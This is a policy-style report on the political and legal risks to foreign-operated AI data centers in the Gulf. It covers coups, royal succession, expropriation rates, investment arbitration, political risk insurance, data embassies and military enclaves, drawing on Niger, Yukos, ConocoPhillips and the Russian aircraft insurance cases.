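A coup can replace the government that signed an agreement while the foreign facility stays in place. On July 26, 2023, soldiers led by General Abdourahamane Tchiani overthrew Niger's elected president, Mohamed Bazoum. The United States had about 1,000 troops in the country and a drone base at Agadez that cost about $110 million to build. France had about 1,500 troops there, and the French state-controlled company Orano ran a uranium mine.

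| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| December 2023 | The last French troops left |
| March 2024 | The junta ended its military agreement with the United States |
| August 2024 | American troops handed over the Agadez base |
| September 2024 | The American withdrawal ended |
| December 2024 | Orano said it had lost operational control of the Somaïr mine |
| June 2025 | Niger nationalized the mine |

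The United States lost its main site for watching armed groups in the Sahel. It flew its drones and weapons out, but Niger kept the runway and buildings. Orano lost its 63.4 percent stake in the uranium mine and could not export its uranium. About 1,300 tonnes of concentrate, worth roughly €250 million, were at the site when Niger nationalized the mine.

The American withdrawal was orderly because the two governments negotiated it and the junta wanted the troops to go. An AI company would be in Orano's position if the new government wanted the company's assets. Niger controlled the roads and borders, so it could keep the uranium in the country long before it claimed ownership. A Gulf government could keep chips in the country by refusing to let cargo planes leave, but this would not work for model weights.

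The nationalization came almost 23 months after the coup, but an operator in a similar position could have less time to prepare. The junta stopped cooperating with France at once and gradually made the mine unworkable for Orano, so most of the damage was done before the formal decree. As in the Iranian revolution of 1979, the new rulers inherited facilities that the old government had welcomed for its own reasons.

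Niger is a weak guide to how likely a coup is in the Gulf. It is one of the world's poorest countries and had already had four successful coups since independence. Abu Dhabi's last forced change of ruler was in 1966, when Sheikh Zayed replaced his brother Shakhbut with British support. In Sharjah, another of the seven emirates, a brother of the ruler tried to take power in 1987 and failed. For investors there, a quarrel within a ruling family is a more likely danger than a coup like Niger's.

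### How power passes in the UAE and Saudi Arabia

The rulers of the UAE's seven emirates elect one of themselves president for a renewable five-year term. In practice they have always chosen the ruler of Abu Dhabi, which has most of the country's oil. Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed became president in May 2022, one day after his half-brother Khalifa died. He had already run the country for years because Khalifa was ill.

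The important choice is therefore who rules Abu Dhabi, and the ruling family makes it in private. In March 2023 Sheikh Mohamed named his eldest son, Khaled, crown prince and made his own brothers Tahnoun and Hazza deputy rulers. Tahnoun controls G42, the company building the campus, and might still control it when Khaled succeeds his father. Khaled might then leave G42 with his uncle or want someone closer to himself to run it.

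In Saudi Arabia, the king chooses a crown prince from among the descendants of the kingdom's founder, King Abdulaziz. A council of princes created in 2006 is supposed to approve the choice. King Salman replaced two crown princes between 2015 and 2017, the second with his own son, Mohammed bin Salman. The monarchy remained stable throughout, but the property of some of the richest Saudis soon proved insecure.

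### The Ritz-Carlton detentions

On November 4, 2017, Saudi authorities began detaining princes, officials and businessmen and held many of them at the Ritz-Carlton hotel in Riyadh. A new anti-corruption committee headed by the crown prince ran the operation. In January 2018 the attorney general said the state had reached settlements worth more than 400 billion riyals ($106 billion) in property, shares, cash and other assets. The government did not publish a full account, so outsiders could not check this figure. The New York Times reported that 17 detainees had needed hospital treatment for physical abuse, which the government denied.

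The Saudi state acquired about 36 percent of the construction company Saudi Binladin Group and 60 percent of the broadcaster MBC, whose founder kept the rest. Both companies continued to operate and kept their contracts with foreign suppliers and partners, but a different person now made the decisions.

Control of an AI campus could change in a similar way without any police going there. Suppose a future ruler of Abu Dhabi distrusted Sheikh Tahnoun. Officials could detain him or, more probably, ask him to transfer his interest in G42 to a state fund. OpenAI would still have its contract and Oracle would still have its engineers, but the new controller might want closer ties with China or be less tolerant of American security rules.

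On paper such a transfer would look like a voluntary sale between Emiratis. The American partners would probably have no claim unless their own contracts or shares lost value. If American investors owned most of G42 by then, as Emirati officials have promised, the ruler would find it harder to replace the management quietly.

### How often states expropriate foreign companies

Standard counts of expropriation cover only foreign investors, so they would leave out the Ritz-Carlton settlements. The best-known count, by the business scholar Stephen Kobrin, found 511 acts of forced divestment in developing countries from 1960 to 1976, affecting 1,535 firms. Kobrin counted all the firms a country took in one industry in one year as a single act. He included forced sales and coerced contract changes that transferred ownership, as well as formal expropriations.

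The number of acts of expropriation peaked at 83 in 1975, around the time of the Gulf oil takeovers, and then fell quickly. Michael Minor, who extended the count, found only about 17 acts from 1980 to 1992, most of them in the first few years. Christopher Hajzler found a modest revival from 1993 to 2006, to a few acts a year, an unusually large share of them in oil and mining. These counts all end before Russia's takeovers since 2022 and Niger's in 2025.

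Seizures fell partly because many governments had already taken the oil fields and mines they most wanted. They had also become better at taxing and regulating foreign companies, as Kobrin argued, and so had less need to own them. By the 1980s many needed foreign capital to deal with their debts.

Oil, mining, utilities and banks were the most vulnerable to seizure relative to the foreign investment in them. Manufacturing was safer, especially where a factory depended on its foreign parent for technology. An AI data center is as immovable as a power station but, like those factories, depends on foreign technology.

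### What these rates imply for one campus

To turn the counts into a rough probability, suppose the acts were spread evenly across 100 host countries with 10 industries each. If there are *a* acts a year, the chance that a particular country takes property in a particular industry at least once in ten years is:

P = 1 − (1 − a/1,000)^10

| Rate used | Acts a year | Chance over ten years |
|---|---|---|
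| Peak year, 1975 | 83 | 58% |
| Average, 1960 to 1976 | 30 | 26% |
| Average, 1980 to 1992 | 1.3 | 1.3% |
| Illustrative rate for recent decades | 3 | 3% |

The estimate changes by a factor of more than 40 depending on the period. Three percent is a reasonable starting point for a Gulf campus today, but an investor in 1968 who relied on data from the early 1960s, when expropriations were rare, would have badly underestimated the risk over the following decade. The formula treats every year as independent, but expropriations come in waves because governments copy one another and react to the same changes in prices and politics.

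It also does not account for what is unusual about the UAE. The country is rich, wants more American chips and already has great influence over the campus's builder, all of which should lower the risk of an open seizure. But the risk may be higher because no industry in the old counts had an asset that governments thought might decide a military contest.

No seizure of an AI data center has been recorded, but this is weak evidence that the risk is low. When an event has not happened in n years of observation, a common rule puts its highest plausible annual rate at about 3/n. If 100 large foreign-operated AI sites had each run for three years, n would be 300 and the limit would be 1 percent per site per year. Each site could still face a risk of almost 10 percent over ten years.

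An estimate of seizure risk can account for war, coups and succession by using a higher annual rate for crisis years. If the annual risk is 0.3 percent in eight calm years and ten times that, or 3 percent, in two crisis years, the ten-year risk is 1 − (0.997⁸ × 0.97²), or about 8 percent, most of it from the two crisis years. The multiplier of ten is a guess, and someone who thinks a war would make the UAE align more closely with Washington would use a lower one.

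These figures cover only open takings. Coerced access costs the host less, so its probability over ten years is probably well above 8 percent.

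## Investment treaties, arbitration and insurance

A company that builds abroad can try to recover losses from a seizure by bringing a claim against the host state before international arbitrators or by buying insurance in advance. Both have worked for some owners, but they would each leave large gaps in protection for an American company in Abu Dhabi.

### How a claim against a state works

In an investment treaty, states promise to protect one another's investors. Most such treaties let an investor bring a claim directly against the host state before a panel of arbitrators, usually three, instead of in the host's courts. At least 2,608 investment agreements are in force, according to *AI Data Center Buildout*, the law firm Quinn Emanuel's guide to using them for data centers.

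The claimant must have the nationality of another treaty state and own something the treaty protects. Protected assets can include shares, loans, leases, permits and contract rights as well as buildings and machines. In a data center project, one company may hold the land, another the chips and a third the electricity contract, and each would have to qualify separately.

The claimant must then show that the state broke a promise in the treaty. Direct expropriation is usually easy to prove, because the state has taken the property or transferred its title. Indirect expropriation, including the creeping kind, leaves the owner with the title but little else, as Russia's temporary management did. Recent American treaties require tribunals to consider the economic harm, the investor's reasonable expectations and the character of the government's action. In one case that Quinn Emanuel cites, Peru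 revoked the decree behind a Canadian company's silver project after local protests. Nobody had seized a mine, but the tribunal found indirect expropriation.

Most treaties also promise "fair and equitable treatment", which can cover coercion and harassment, so a company could bring a claim if officials threatened its managers to get access to a model. But it would have to make the threats public while its staff and machines were still in the country.

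A host state's best defense would often be national security. Many treaties exempt measures that protect essential security, and some let the state judge for itself what is necessary. In 2011, India canceled a contract for satellite spectrum, partly to reserve the spectrum for the military. In 2016, a tribunal found that security needs justified taking back 60 percent of it and that India had expropriated the other 40 percent. A state that took a whole AI cluster but needed only half of it for its army might similarly owe compensation for the other half.

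If the claimant wins, it normally gets money. Tribunals rarely order a state to return a facility, and they cannot enforce such an order themselves.

Many claims go to the International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes (ICSID), part of the World Bank Group. Courts in its member states must treat its monetary awards as final domestic judgments and cannot reconsider the case. Creditors usually enforce other awards under the New York Convention, which lets courts refuse enforcement on limited grounds. In either case, a creditor can generally seize only property the state uses commercially. This excludes embassies but may include a state-owned office tower.

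### Treaty coverage in the Gulf

American investors have no investment treaty with the three Gulf states that have the largest AI ambitions.

| Host state | US treaty with investor arbitration |
|---|---|
| Bahrain | Investment treaty, in force since 2001 |
| Oman | Free trade agreement, in force since 2009 |
| UAE | None |
| Saudi Arabia | None |
| Qatar | None |

Even the two existing agreements differ on security. The agreement with Oman exempts measures that a state "considers necessary" for its essential security, so a tribunal would have little room to question Oman's judgment. Bahrain's treaty exempts "necessary" measures without specifying who decides whether a measure is necessary.

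Companies often get around a missing treaty by owning the investment through a subsidiary in a third country that has a treaty with the host state. ConocoPhillips, an American company, brought its claim against Venezuela under a Dutch treaty, according to Cleary Gottlieb (2026). France, Germany and Switzerland have treaties with the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Qatar, so an American company could hold its share of a Gulf campus through a French, German or Swiss subsidiary.

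A mailbox company in Zurich may not qualify for treaty protection, however. Some treaties require real business activity in the third country or let the host deny protection to companies controlled by investors from outside the treaty countries. A tribunal may also reject a claim as an abuse of process if the company set up the structure after the dispute became foreseeable. A company that reorganized now might have to explain its timing, given the Iranian attacks and the arguments over chip exports in 2026.

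Hajjaji notes that investors often own Gulf data centers through holding companies in free zones such as Abu Dhabi Global Market. This is convenient for financing, but such a company is Emirati, so a foreign parent would usually have to bring any treaty claim. Claims against Saudi Arabia face a further difficulty because, when it joined ICSID, it reserved the right not to submit disputes about "acts of sovereignty", which its own administrative courts cannot review either.

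A company not covered by a treaty can still negotiate an arbitration clause. Investors in the UAE often choose Abu Dhabi Global Market or the Dubai International Financial Centre as the legal seat, because both have their own courts and use English common law. Either suits an ordinary commercial dispute, such as one over late rent. London or Singapore would be safer for a dispute over government seizure, because the courts at the seat can cancel an award and those courts would be outside the host state. The contract should also include a waiver of state immunity.

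Otherwise the company would depend on Washington to take up its case, and the two governments might settle it as part of a larger bargain. After the Iranian revolution, the United States and Iran created a special tribunal for such claims, but only because the United States was holding billions of dollars of Iranian assets.

### Who could claim for the Abu Dhabi campus

If the UAE took Stargate UAE from G42, G42 could not bring a treaty claim, because an Emirati company is not a foreign investor in the UAE. G42's American partners would have to bring their own claims for whatever they owned.

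Microsoft, Oracle and OpenAI would each need a suitable investment treaty to bring a claim against the state. Microsoft could point to its shares in G42 as an investment, and Oracle to any equipment it had installed. OpenAI would probably have the hardest case. If it only rents computing time, the state could argue that OpenAI is a customer, not an investor, and that a canceled order is a contract dispute. OpenAI's claim would then be against G42, which could reply that it was obeying its government.

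If the planned sale of most of G42 goes ahead, its new American owners could bring treaty claims only if they bought their shares through a company based in a country that has an investment treaty with the UAE.

### What Yukos's shareholders and ConocoPhillips collected

Yukos was Russia's largest oil company until the government charged it with billions of dollars of unpaid taxes and auctioned its main production business in 2004. State-owned Rosneft soon acquired that business. Three shareholder companies registered in Cyprus and the Isle of Man brought claims under the Energy Charter Treaty. Russia objected that Russians controlled these companies, but the tribunal considered only where they were registered. In 2014 it ruled that Russia had used taxes to destroy Yukos and awarded the shareholders $50 billion, after deducting a quarter because Yukos's own tax avoidance had contributed to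 the loss.

Russia then challenged the award in the Dutch courts, which canceled it in 2016, restored it in 2020 and rejected Russia's last appeal in October 2025. By then, Russia owed more than $65 billion with interest. There is no public record of Russia paying any of it, and the shareholders have been pursuing Russian property in several countries.

Venezuela took ConocoPhillips' stakes in three oil projects in 2007. An ICSID tribunal awarded the company about $8.7 billion in 2019, later reduced to $8.5 billion, and a committee rejected Venezuela's attempt to annul the award in January 2025, according to ConocoPhillips' *Note 9—Contingencies and Commitments*.

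ConocoPhillips did better with a smaller claim for breach of contract against PDVSA, Venezuela's state oil company. It started that case in 2014 and won about $2 billion in 2018. It then obtained court orders against PDVSA's property on Caribbean islands, which disrupted PDVSA's exports. Within months PDVSA promised to pay in full, starting with $500 million within 90 days, according to The Daily Herald's *ConocoPhillips has settled with PDVSA*. PDVSA paid roughly $800 million before defaulting.

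| | Yukos shareholders | ConocoPhillips |
|---|---|---|
| Main loss | 2004 | 2007 |
| Main award | $50 billion in 2014 | $8.7 billion in 2019 |
| Years from loss to award | 10 | 12 |
| Years from loss to last challenge | 21 | 18 |
| Amount collected | No known payment by Russia | About $0.8 billion, from the contract case |

ConocoPhillips has thus collected about 8 percent of the roughly $10 billion it won, ignoring interest. Its best hope of collecting more is Citgo, PDVSA's American refining company. A US court ordered a sale to pay creditors with about $20 billion in claims, more than half of them held by ConocoPhillips, according to Fortune (2026). The court approved a bid of about $5.9 billion, less than a third of those claims. The US Treasury has also repeatedly protected Citgo from creditors, and in November 2026 it blocked a seizure until December 18 (Farnetano, 2026, *OFAC frena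 embargo de Citgo hasta el 18 de diciembre de 2026*). A company's home state can therefore delay the company's recovery for foreign policy reasons.

The International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes (ICSID) found that the state paid voluntarily or settled in about 90 percent of its damages awards with a known outcome, according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel. The firm also cites an index that ranked Venezuela, Spain, Russia and Ukraine as the least compliant countries.

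The UAE would probably be much more likely than Russia or Venezuela to pay an arbitration award. It has the money and wants foreign investors, and its state funds own a lot of commercial property in London and New York. Those funds are legally separate from the government, so creditors could not simply seize their buildings, but years of attempts to do so would embarrass Abu Dhabi.

### What political risk insurance covers

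Insurance can pay much sooner than arbitration. Expropriation cover pays when a government takes an investment or deprives the owner of control over it, usually after a waiting period of six months to a year. War cover, often sold as "political violence" cover, pays for damage from war, revolution or terrorism. Ordinary property insurance usually excludes war, so a data center owner needs separate cover against missile strikes.

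Once an insurer has paid the owner, it can take over the owner's claim against the host state. The state would then owe money to the insurer, and that debt may be harder to ignore if the insurer is a government agency.

The US International Development Finance Corporation (DFC) can insure up to $1 billion per project, normally covering no more than 90 percent of the investment. It was founded to support projects in poorer countries. Congress loosened the restrictions on its work in richer countries in late 2025, but an AI campus in the UAE would still be an unusual project for it. The World Bank's Multilateral Investment Guarantee Agency (MIGA) carries roughly $250 million of risk per project itself and arranges more through other insurers.

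The private market includes Lloyd's of London, AIG and Chubb. One insurer typically risks up to a few hundred million dollars on a project, and a broker might assemble around $3 billion from dozens of insurers. All of these sources together would provide perhaps $4 billion for a single campus, although the figure changes with the market and would probably be lower in the Gulf after the 2026 war.

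Insurance policies usually pay the book value of the investment and would not cover the profits a company expected to earn from a new model. Coerced access would be nearly impossible to insure against, since the operator keeps its property and may have signed an agreement.

### The London judgment on aircraft lost in Russia

The largest recent test of such insurance came from the Western planes that Russia kept after invading Ukraine. The five-month trial in London's High Court concerned 147 aircraft and 16 separate engines, insured for more than $4.5 billion, according to the court's judgment summary, *Russian Aircraft Lessor Policy Claims* (2025).

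The leasing companies had to prove that they had lost planes that were still flying. The war-risk insurers argued that a plane was lost only if its owner had no realistic prospect of ever recovering it, which their lawyer defined as a chance of 10 percent or less. In *Russian Aircraft Lessor Policy Claims*, the judge, Butcher (2025), rejected this test and required owners to show only that they would more likely than not be without the plane for the rest of its commercial life.

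This test would be easier to meet for AI chips than for planes, which can fly for 25 years. Saudi law allows temporary possession for up to six years, which is longer than most AI chips would last.

Which insurers had to pay depended on what caused the loss. The policies' war section covered "confiscation, nationalisation, seizure, restraint, detention, appropriation" and requisition by a government, while the "all risks" section covered most other causes. If the airlines had kept the planes for commercial reasons, the all-risks insurers would have been liable. Butcher found that the cause was a Russian government order of March 10, 2022, which banned the export of aircraft, so the war-risk insurers had to pay.

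This distinction cost AerCap, the largest leasing company, a lot of money. Its remaining loss was $2.05 billion, but its war cover was limited to $1.2 billion. The court awarded it about $1 billion, and awarded all the companies a total of £809 million, the largest sum a UK court had ever awarded, according to Legal 500.

Insurers had also tried to withdraw as the danger grew. Genesis, another leasing company, had a policy that its insurers could change with seven days' notice. In February 2022 they shortened the notice period to 48 hours and then to 24. On March 1 the lead insurer gave notice that the policy would stop covering Russia on March 3. The lead insurer did not have to pay, but the others did, because the lead insurer had lacked the authority to change the policy for them.

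The "grip of the peril" principle helped other owners. It requires an insurer to pay for a loss that occurs after cover ends if the danger had already taken hold of the property. Butcher found that Russian restrictions had taken hold by March 5. The next relevant cancellation of cover took effect at the end of March 8, two days before the final loss, according to Quadrant Chambers' *Russian Aviation*.

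Insurers can often cancel war cover for planes and ships at short notice, while MIGA and the DFC sell multi-year policies that they cannot cancel just because the risk has risen. A data center owner should therefore check how quickly its insurers can cancel.

Insurers might also cite export controls as a reason not to pay for seized chips. In the aircraft case, they argued that American and European sanctions prohibited payment. Butcher disagreed, reasoning that paying a Western owner who wanted its planes back did not help Russia obtain or use them. The same reasoning should apply to chips taken from an American owner, though an American court might rule differently.

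AerCap recorded a charge of $2.7 billion in 2022 for losses in Russia and Ukraine, and the judgment brought its total recoveries to about $2.5 billion, according to the company (AerCap, 2025). About $1.3 billion of that came in 2023, when it began settling with Russian airlines and insurers.

The trial court refused permission to appeal, but the Court of Appeal granted it to Chubb, Fidelis and Lloyd's on March 31, 2026 (Tobin 2026, *War Risks Insurers Win Bid to Appeal UK Ruling on Jets Lost*). One issue is whether there was a total loss, according to 7KBW, a group of barristers that includes some of the insurers' lawyers. In October 2026 a separate trial began over policies that the Russian airlines had taken out. The reinsurers in that case argue that Russian law prevents leasing companies from claiming directly on those policies, according to Law360's *New Russia Aircraft Trial Tests Claims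 Against Reinsurers*.

### A $30 billion campus

Suppose foreign investors own a $30 billion campus, about the cost of Stargate UAE, and the host state takes it soon after completion. The owners have $4 billion of insurance, which pays after a year. They also win compensation for the other $26 billion, but the state pays only a fraction f of it, ten years after the seizure, with 4 percent annual interest. If the owners could have earned 8 percent elsewhere, the value of both payments on the day of the seizure, in billions of dollars, is:

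V = 4/1.08 + f × 26 × (1.04/1.08)^10

| Share of the $26 billion the state pays | Value on the day of seizure | Share of the $30 billion |
|---|---|---|
| All | $21.5 billion | 72% |
| Half | $12.6 billion | 42% |
| 8%, as ConocoPhillips has collected so far | $5.1 billion | 17% |

Even full payment would leave the owners more than a quarter short, because of the delay. Legal fees would reduce it further.

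AerCap did much better than this because it had bought insurance for a large part of its loss. The entire insurance market probably could not cover a large part of the loss of one AI campus. Owners can reduce this problem by building several smaller sites in different countries, each with its own policies.

### Whether compensation would deter a seizure

Delaying compensation gives the host state a form of credit. If it can borrow at 4 percent and eventually pays owners and insurers half of the $30 billion, the seizure costs it the equivalent of $15 billion on the first day. A gigawatt rents for about $24 billion a year, so a state that could keep the campus running would cover that cost in about eight months, and full compensation would equal only 15 months' rent.

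The prospect of paying compensation is thus unlikely, on its own, to deter a state that urgently wants the machines and can operate them. A government that expects AI to decide a war within a year will not worry much about an award it might have to pay in ten years. The threat of a claim matters more to a government that wants something less urgent, such as higher rent or more local control. A claim can also lead to a settlement before a final award. In 2021, Germany paid the Swedish company Vattenfall €1.4 billion for closing its nuclear plants early, about a third of what the company had claimed.

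Insurance from the DFC might deter a host state somewhat more, because the US government would have its own money at stake from the start. But an owner with good coverage might take fewer precautions, for example by leaving valuable model weights on the site.

Compensation cannot repair some losses. A tribunal could estimate what a developer lost in sales after a government copied its model weights, but the government could keep using the copy after paying. If a company lost a year of research while waiting for replacement chips, compensation would not undo the progress its competitors made in that time. If an intelligence service read customers' conversations with a model, the people it identified might be in prison before the arbitrators were appointed. Those people would also have no part in the case, which would concern only the company's investment.

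## Data embassies, bases and other legal enclaves

Arbitration and insurance pay only after a seizure. A host state can also give up some of its power over a site in advance, as it does when it lets another country open an embassy. Several governments have offered or proposed "data embassies", in which the host treats all or part of a data center as subject to another state's law.

### Estonia's servers in Luxembourg

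Estonia's government runs most of its services online and wanted copies of its most important records abroad in case of an invasion or cyberattack. Euronews (2019) reported that it tested a Microsoft cloud in 2014 but did not get the control it wanted. In June 2017 it signed an agreement to use space in a data center provided by Luxembourg, and by 2019 it was paying €200,000 to €300,000 a year.

*Projet de loi portant approbation* (2017), the bill that put Estonia's agreement with Luxembourg before Luxembourg's Chambre des Députés, contains the agreement's full text. The agreement makes the rooms that house Estonia's equipment "inviolable", so Luxembourg cannot search or requisition them and its courts cannot seize them for a debt. No official, soldier or police officer may enter without Estonia's approval, which is presumed in a fire or similar emergency. Estonia's equipment is immune from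 all legal process, and its data has the status of a state archive.

According to the bill's explanatory notes, Estonia's data center in Luxembourg is not legally an embassy, and the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations does not apply to it. Luxembourg's law still applies where international and EU law leave gaps. Estonia's chief information officer therefore exaggerated in telling Euronews that the site was "our territory, our jurisdiction". The agreement also gives no immunity to people, so Luxembourg could arrest a technician. A real embassy has more protection because the Vienna Convention, unlike the agreement, has no exception for fires.

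The agreement does not mention electricity. Luxembourg must provide the rooms "in full working condition", which presumably includes power and cooling.

Either country can end the agreement with 24 months' notice. Luxembourg may then hand the equipment and data only to Estonia's authorized representative. If Luxembourg cannot tell who that is, it must protect the equipment and data as it does its own archives until a legal representative appears. This rule would matter if a foreign army occupied Estonia and installed a new government.

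Monaco opened a similar site in July 2021, according to the Luxembourg government's *E-embassies in Luxembourg*. The legal scholar Mando Rachovitsa argues that Estonia's example shows a state can exercise digital sovereignty outside its own territory, according to Legal Theory Blog's *Rachovitsa on the Data Embassy Model* (2026). Estonia, however, was worried about losing its own territory and has so far done this only in a country it trusted. An American company in the Gulf would need protection from the host itself.

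### Bahrain's law on foreign data

Bahrain's *Legislative Decree No. 56 of 2018*, in the Ministry of Legal Affairs' translation, protects foreign customers' data but not the building or machines that hold it. If the cabinet has approved both the data center and the customer's home country, only that country's courts and authorities can order access to the data. A provider that receives such an order must send a copy to Bahrain's attorney general, so Bahrain learns what foreign investigators are looking for.

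The law covers software and computation results as well as stored files, so it should protect model weights that an American developer puts on another company's cloud. It may not protect weights that a company keeps on its own cloud, because it covers only what a customer transfers to a provider.

The cabinet can withdraw its approval of a country or data center at any time, and the protection then lasts another 120 days. The law also did not protect Amazon's sites in Bahrain from Iran's attacks.

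### Saudi Arabia's three kinds of hub

Saudi Arabia published a more ambitious proposal, the draft Global AI Hub Law, on April 14, 2025. A hub would be a data center, or a physically separate part of one. There would be three types, which the law firms Clyde & Co, in *Saudi Arabia releases a draft Global AI Hub Law redefining digital jurisdiction* (2025), and CMS, in *Shaping the future of data sovereignty* (2025), describe in detail:

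| | Private hub | Extended hub | Virtual hub |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | A foreign government | An approved company | A company incorporated in Saudi Arabia |
| Users | Only that government | The operator or its subscribers | The company's customers |
| Governing law | The foreign government's | That of the foreign country that signed the agreement | For customers' content, that of their home country |
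| Approval | Treaty with Saudi Arabia | Treaty, plus an agreement with the operator | Saudi regulator's approval |
| Immunities | Similar to an embassy's | Unclear | None specified |

A private hub's immunities would cover its staff as well as its premises, data and communications, which is broader protection than Estonia got. Saudi Arabia would also promise in the treaty to safeguard the hub's connectivity and resources. According to O'Connell (2025), in *KSA*, Saudi officials could enter only in emergencies such as a fire. *Saudi Arabia Invites Global Feedback on Draft Global AI Hub Law* (Singh, 2025) includes cybersecurity threats among those emergencies. This exception could be very broad, since any big data center faces such threats every day.

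An American cloud company would probably want an extended hub, which could hold its own models and its customers' work under American law. The US government would have to sign a treaty and guarantee that the company followed the rules, according to Pinsent Masons' *Saudi Arabia offers data sovereignty to foreign countries with 'AI hub' law*. CMS found the draft law unclear about whether extended hubs would get the same immunities as private hubs. Al Tamimi & Company's *Saudi Arabia Unveils Draft AI Law* (2025) offers the interpretation that they would get the same terms unless the parties agree otherwise. Outside the hub, the operator would normally remain subject to Saudi law.

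In a virtual hub, Saudi Arabia would keep the right to "take action" if it reasonably considered that the content could harm the kingdom or any other state, or interfere in another state's affairs. That might include an American military workload used to choose targets in Iran, or a chatbot that helped Saudi dissidents plan a protest.

### What 120 days would allow

The Saudi Council of Ministers could end any hub arrangement to protect national security or sovereignty, or if diplomatic relations ended. The host could therefore cancel the protection during the kind of crisis in which the operator needed it.

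Accounts differ on what would happen after any termination. Pinsent Masons reports that the law would continue to apply for at least 120 days so that users could move their data. EnterpriseAM describes the 120 days as time for foreign governments to retrieve data. According to Al Tamimi's article-by-article summary, the 120 days would apply only to virtual hubs, and the treaty would set the period for the other two types. This version is probably right because it is the most specific.

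For model weights, 120 days is far more than enough. A few terabytes would take a few minutes to send over a 100-gigabit-per-second connection. Customers' files could take much longer. At the same speed, 100 petabytes would take 93 days:

(100 × 10¹⁵ bytes × 8 bits) / (100 × 10⁹ bits per second) = 8 million seconds

Moving the hardware would be much harder. A 1-gigawatt campus with 4,900 racks would have to ship 41 a day to finish within the transition period. The host might not let the racks leave at all, because the period is for moving data and services. Even Luxembourg's 24 months is less than half the time over which a server is usually written off.

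### Whether Saudi Arabia or the UAE has such a law

The Saudi law does not appear to have passed. The World Economic Forum still called it a draft in May 2026, and CMS's guide *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia* says the kingdom has not enacted it. There is no public sign of enactment or a revised text since then, although DGA Group's *Saudi Arabia's New Digital Economy* (2026) reports that Saudi regulators issued many other AI policies in 2026.

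G42 has promoted "digital embassies" to foreign governments, but the UAE does not seem to have published a law that makes a foreign data center inviolable. Its closest equivalent is a financial free zone such as Abu Dhabi Global Market, where federal criminal law still applies, so the police can make arrests.

In 2023, India's finance minister proposed data embassies in a financial zone in Gujarat. At Davos in January 2026, Malaysia's digital minister said that countries short of water and energy were struggling to build enough data centers of their own, according to Digital Watch's *Digital Embassies for Sovereign AI* (2026). The research firm Gartner expects at least 15 percent of countries in volatile regions to have formal data embassy agreements by 2029, up from only a few countries today, according to Davison's *Boom in data embassies predicted as nations combat 'digital bullseye' risk*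 (2026).

The World Economic Forum's *AI Infrastructure in the Age of Sovereignty* (2026), written with the consulting firm Bain, distinguishes treaties like Luxembourg's from national laws like Bahrain's. A treaty gives stronger protection, but a law can take effect sooner. The paper recommends logging every request the host makes for data, having a joint commission review the logs, and holding regular drills to move the work elsewhere. It also suggests time-limited guarantees that a surge in the host's demand will not displace the guest's work. In principle, such guarantees would address wartime requisition.

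The paper is mainly about governments that want computing power they cannot build at home. It covers hosts that turn hostile in much less depth, though it warns that diplomatic tensions could interrupt access. If a host did turn hostile, having practiced the move would probably help the guest more than any immunity, because it would not depend on the host keeping its word.

### Military bases

States have given up much more authority to foreign armies than to foreign data centers. A status-of-forces agreement sets out which country can prosecute, tax and search foreign troops. Under NATO's 1951 agreement, the home state has the first right to try a soldier for a crime committed on duty, and the host state has that right for most other crimes.

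A foreign military base usually remains the host's territory, and the host can ask the troops to leave. The Philippine Senate rejected a new treaty for the American naval base at Subic Bay in 1991, and the US Navy left the next year. In 2005, Uzbekistan gave American forces 180 days to leave an air base, and they complied, as they later did in Niger.

The US naval base at Guantánamo Bay is an exception because it has withstood pressure from its host state. Cuba leased the land to the United States in 1903, and under a 1934 treaty the lease ends only if both governments agree or the United States leaves. Cuba has wanted the land back since its revolution. In 1964 it cut off the base's water, and the US Navy shipped in water and built a desalination plant. The base survived because it had troops, access by sea and a government willing to pay for everything it needed.

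The US military could give an AI campus similar protection by leasing the land and letting companies operate there as contractors. The host would have to allow commercial work on a military site, and American troops would have to guard it. European and African customers might not want their data on an American base. Iran would also have a stronger reason to attack, since the campus would be on a real military site.

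### British territory on Cyprus

The strongest kind of enclave is sovereign territory, which Britain has in Cyprus. When Cyprus became independent in 1960, Britain kept two areas, Akrotiri and Dhekelia, which cover about 98 square miles and have their own police and courts. Because they are British territory, Cyprus has no jurisdiction there and no lease to cancel.

Even there, Britain depends on Cyprus's public utility for electricity, and many of the workers are Cypriots. Britain also promised in 1960 not to allow civilian businesses in the areas unless they were connected with military needs. It could run a computing center for its air force at Akrotiri, but a commercial AI campus would break that promise.

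Britain already ruled Cyprus and only had to keep part of it for its bases. The Abu Dhabi campus would need about a tenth as much land, but the UAE would have to cede it, and its constitution forbids giving up any territory. No American AI company has bargaining power comparable to Britain's, and a Gulf ruler would seem to have little reason to accept a permanent foreign territory in exchange for chips that will be obsolete in a few years.

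### The embassy in Tehran

On February 14, 1979, an armed group overran the US embassy in Tehran. Iran's new government sent help and returned the building to the Americans within hours. On November 4, students seized the embassy. Ayatollah Khomeini, the country's leader, approved of the occupation, and the government let the students stay. The embassy had the same legal protection on both days, so the outcomes differed because of what Iran's rulers wanted.

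The United States took the case to the International Court of Justice, which ordered Iran in December to return the embassy and release the hostages. Iran did not appear in court but sent letters arguing that the occupation was a marginal part of a long history of American interference.

In its judgment of May 24, 1980, the court found that the students were not at first acting for the state, but that Iran had broken its duty to protect the embassy. Once Khomeini endorsed the occupation, it became an act of the state. The court also rejected spying by diplomats as a justification, because Iran could have expelled the diplomats or broken off relations.

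The International Court of Justice ruled unanimously that Iran had to free the hostages and give up the embassy, but Iran did not comply. It held the last 52 hostages until January 1981, releasing them after 444 days under a negotiated deal that also covered its frozen assets. It never returned the building. The court had ruled less than six months after the United States brought the case, so a faster ruling would not have solved the problem.

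Embassy staff shredded some secret documents as the students broke in, but Iranians pieced many of them back together and published them. Destroying the encryption keys for model weights would work better, since nobody could recover the weights from the encrypted copies.

### Court orders, soldiers and the power switch

An enclave is most useful against routine legal orders. Under a treaty like Luxembourg's, an operator ordered to hand over customers' data could cite a clause that forbids the search. A requisition under the UAE's martial law statute would also break such a treaty. Officials who care about the law, or about relations with Washington, would probably drop the demand or ask for less.

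For the Abu Dhabi campus, such a treaty would need unusual terms. Luxembourg's agreement protects a foreign state's property, but much of the property in Abu Dhabi probably belongs to G42, so the UAE would be promising to stay out of an Emirati company's premises. That promise would mean little unless American staff controlled the doors and passwords. The treaty would also need exceptions for ordinary lawsuits, or an injured construction worker might have nobody to sue.

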